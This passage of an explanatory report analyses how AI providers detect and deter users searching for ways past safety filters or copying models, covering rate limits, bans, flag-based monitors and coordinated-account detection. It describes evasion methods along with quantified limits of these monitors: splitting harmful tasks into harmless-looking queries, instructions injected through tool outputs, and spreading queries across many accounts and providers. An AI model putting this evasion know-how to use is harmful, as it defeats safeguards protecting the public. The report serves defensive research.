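| Rate limit | Queries per account in a given period | The speed of a search | Heavy users, such as firms that process many documents |
| Identity check | Documents, phone numbers or payment details | Accounts per person | New users, and people who lack documents or want privacy |
| Ban | An account's flags and other signs of misuse | Queries per account | Wrongly flagged users and anyone who shares their account |
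| Batch-level monitoring | Patterns over many queries or accounts | How long a search goes unnoticed | Users whose legitimate work is repetitive or coordinated |

A rate limit slows a search but doesn't cap the total number of queries. If each account may send 100 queries a day, 500,000 queries take almost 14 years on one account but five days on 1,000 accounts.

To spare ordinary heavy users, a provider can tighten the limit only for accounts that are repeatedly flagged. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic does this to accounts that keep trying to extract the reasoning its models write before answering. On 24 September 2026, the company also resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. While blocked requests were free, a failed query cost a searcher less money than a successful one.

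Charging for blocked queries is a modest barrier by itself. At an assumed price of 1 cent per request, 250,000 blocked queries cost $2,500. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that ordinary users can also pay for requests that were wrongly blocked.

Identity checks make accounts more expensive or limit each person to a few. Under the ten-flag rule, someone with one account can make about 20 queries before it closes if the filter flags half of them. If each query has a one in 500,000 chance of success, the chance that any of the 20 succeeds is about one in 25,000.

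Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, note that opening new accounts takes money and effort, and that moving between accounts may itself look unusual. They suggest that providers consider stronger identity or payment checks. Banks already have to verify their customers, which could help a provider identify who is behind an account.

Anthropic has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Students, researchers and small companies therefore face extra checks. These checks are probably less effective against organisations than against individuals, because an organisation can involve many people.

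The effectiveness of a ban depends heavily on how quickly it happens. The ten-flag rule closes an account automatically, whereas an investigation takes time. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators review suspicious activity and try to identify who is behind it, and the company bans the accounts involved. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to model copying, some less than two hours after an attack began.

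Two hours is fast for an investigation, but an account sending one query per second can send 7,200 queries in that time. A search of 500,000 queries would then use up about 70 accounts instead of 25,000. A rate limit can make such a slow ban much more effective. At one query per minute, each account sends only 120 queries before the ban, and the search needs about 4,200 accounts.

The best public evidence that such controls work together comes from efforts to stop model copying. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that the company's new methods cut the data copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes a 10- to 100-fold drop in the reasoning text extracted. The methods also include classifiers and restrictions on access to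 the models' reasoning, so the result does not show how much the account controls achieved alone. According to 许, Anthropic also gave up meaningful revenue, because the copiers had been paying customers who used trillions of tokens.

Limits at one provider do not cap the total number of queries in a campaign that uses several. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) report in a joint advisory on Chinese AI companies that campaigns to copy models spread their requests across providers and platforms. Doing this probably helps someone searching for a way past a filter less than it helps someone copying a model, because one company's filter reveals little about another's unless they share weaknesses. But customers can often reach the same model through several cloud platforms, and a searcher gets a separate allowance on each one if the provider counts flags separately. Anthropic shares technical signs of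 copying campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

### Detecting a search within one account

Ordinary users rarely trigger flags, so a search that triggers many of them soon stands out if it stays in one account. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, gives a formula for how quickly a monitor can recognise this kind of difference. If ordinary users trigger flags on a share p of their queries and a searcher on a larger share c, a monitor needs on average at least about

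ln(1/α) / [c·ln(c/p) + (1 − c)·ln((1 − c)/(1 − p))]

queries to detect the searcher, where α is the probability of a false alarm. Khilar applies the formula to the topics of queries, but the same mathematics works for flags. The table uses α = one in a million, so that a million ordinary accounts would produce about one false alarm.

| Searcher's flag rate | Queries needed if ordinary users' flag rate is 1% | Queries needed if it is 0.05% |
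|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 10% | 96 | 32 |
| 2% | about 3,500 | about 250 |

A real monitor needs more queries than this, because it does not know the searcher's flag rate in advance and ordinary users' flags come in clusters. In the table, reducing the filter's false alarm rate from 1% to 0.05% lets a monitor recognise the least conspicuous searcher about 14 times sooner.

Counting flags does not help when each request looks harmless, so Brown and colleagues tested monitors that read the requests. To build their question set, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, they had an AI model rewrite questions from an existing test to make them more dangerous. They kept only the questions that safety-trained models refused to answer, that weak models usually got wrong, and that several strong models answered the same way. About 1% of the candidates met all three criteria, leaving 50 questions on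 biology and a smaller set on cybersecurity.

GPT-5 correctly answered about 1% of the biology questions when asked directly, and about 51% when each was split into several harmless-looking questions. A filter that judges each request separately can therefore miss a harmful task spread across several requests.

Brown and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Llama-Guard-3-8B, an openly available safety classifier, reached 0.60 when it classified the harmless-looking questions one at a time, and 0.76 after training on similar examples.

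The user-level monitor keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a user's history and judges them together. In tests on histories of 10 to 400 queries, this raised the trained classifier's AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the AUC of Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86.

A monitor with an AUC of 0.86 still raises many false alarms. When it was set to catch 90% of harmful users, only 13% to 19% of the users it flagged were harmful. That proportion would be lower on a service where harmful users are rarer than in the test. Suppose one user in 10,000 is harmful, and a much better monitor catches 90% of harmful users while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Among a million users, it would flag 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Such a monitor can select cases for human review, but if it banned users automatically, most of those banned would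 be harmless.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) tested monitors that read a single conversation between a user, an AI agent and the agent's tools. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen smaller requests. In others, a malicious instruction reaches the agent through a tool, for example in an email it reads. A single AI model wrote the agent's messages and simulated the tools.

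Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor configurations. Monitors that rated the agent's actions reached AUCs of 0.95 on split-up requests and 0.99 on malicious instructions from tools. A monitor that rated the conversation's content reached 0.96 on split-up requests but only 0.52 on instructions from tools, little better than guessing.

Flagging harm at the right moment was harder. Pramod and colleagues counted a monitor's first flag as timely if it came after the agent had committed to a harmful step and no later than when the harmful goal was completed. With false alarms allowed on up to 10% of harmless conversations, the best configuration flagged only half of the split-up cases on time, mostly because monitors flagged too early. If the provider mainly needs to decide whether to close an account, an early flag may do little damage. The false-alarm rate matters more, because at 10% an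 ordinary user averages ten flags per 100 conversations.

The benchmark also includes harmful requests that the agent refuses. Pramod and colleagues count flags on many of these as errors because the agent does nothing harmful, and on most models the action-based monitors flagged 28% to 48% of them. A provider trying to detect a search for ways past its filter would want these flags, since refusals make up much of the evidence. Pramod and colleagues note that the benchmark does not measure how well monitors detect someone who is deliberately evading them.

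### Detecting coordinated accounts

Closing each account at its tenth flag does not stop a searcher who has thousands of others, so the provider has to find all of the searcher's accounts. Anthropic used shared payment methods, coordinated timing and technical data about the requests to link accounts in the copying campaigns it described in February 2026. Khilar studied what a provider can do when it has only the content of the queries.

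The main obstacle to detecting a campaign is that ordinary users' activity can also look coordinated. Hundreds of students ask about the same problem before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. As Khilar argues, a monitor can therefore detect a campaign only when the campaign looks more unusual than every group of ordinary users active that week.

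Each week, Khilar's monitor searches for a group of accounts whose queries are jointly unusual and compares it with the most unusual groups of past weeks. He developed the monitor on about one million real chat messages, then stopped changing it and tested it on 17 later weeks that he had not used in its design. He inserted 50 coordinated accounts into each week's traffic. Together they sent about 1,640 queries, and each account was no more active than a typical user.

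In the later weeks, three versions of the monitor caught 86% to 100% of simple campaigns, with false alarms in about 2% of the test samples without a campaign. Monitors that checked each account separately caught almost none, although Khilar tested these only on the development weeks. Detection was worse, and sometimes failed completely, when the campaign's queries looked more like ordinary traffic.

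In these tests, the coordinated accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts being compared. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 coordinated accounts would make up only 0.05%. When Khilar reduced the share to between 0.4% and 2.5%, he found no detector that was sensitive enough while keeping false alarms near the intended rate.

This limit matters for the account example because 25,000 coordinated accounts are 0.25% of a service with ten million active accounts, even if they are all active in the same week. The provider could raise their share by comparing only accounts with several recent flags. If 100,000 ordinary accounts met that condition, the 25,000 would make up a fifth of the group. Khilar did not test this, and ordinary users who trigger flags may resemble one another more than users in general do.

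The monitor also does not distinguish misuse from other coordinated work. Khilar simulated a legitimate team using three or ten accounts to test a model on a standard set of maths questions. One version of the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of development weeks, roughly as often as for a copying campaign. Slowing down every account in a flagged group would therefore penalise customers who are evaluating a product. This kind of monitoring also pools all users' queries, which creates privacy risks even for people it never flags.

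Query monitoring worked better when combined with other evidence. When 30% of a campaign's accounts were already known, Khilar's method found 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts in total. That test used favourable settings, including a known campaign size, so a provider should expect lower detection rates. Still, it suggests that identifying some accounts through payment details or an investigation could expose most of a group, which would make it much harder for the campaign to continue after bans.

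Khilar studied model copying, so applying these results to filter searches is an inference. A filter search may be easier to detect, because it triggers many flags and has a narrow goal. But it may also need far fewer queries, which would give a monitor much less evidence. The example assumes 500,000 queries, while the three copying campaigns that Anthropic described in February together involved more than 16 million exchanges.
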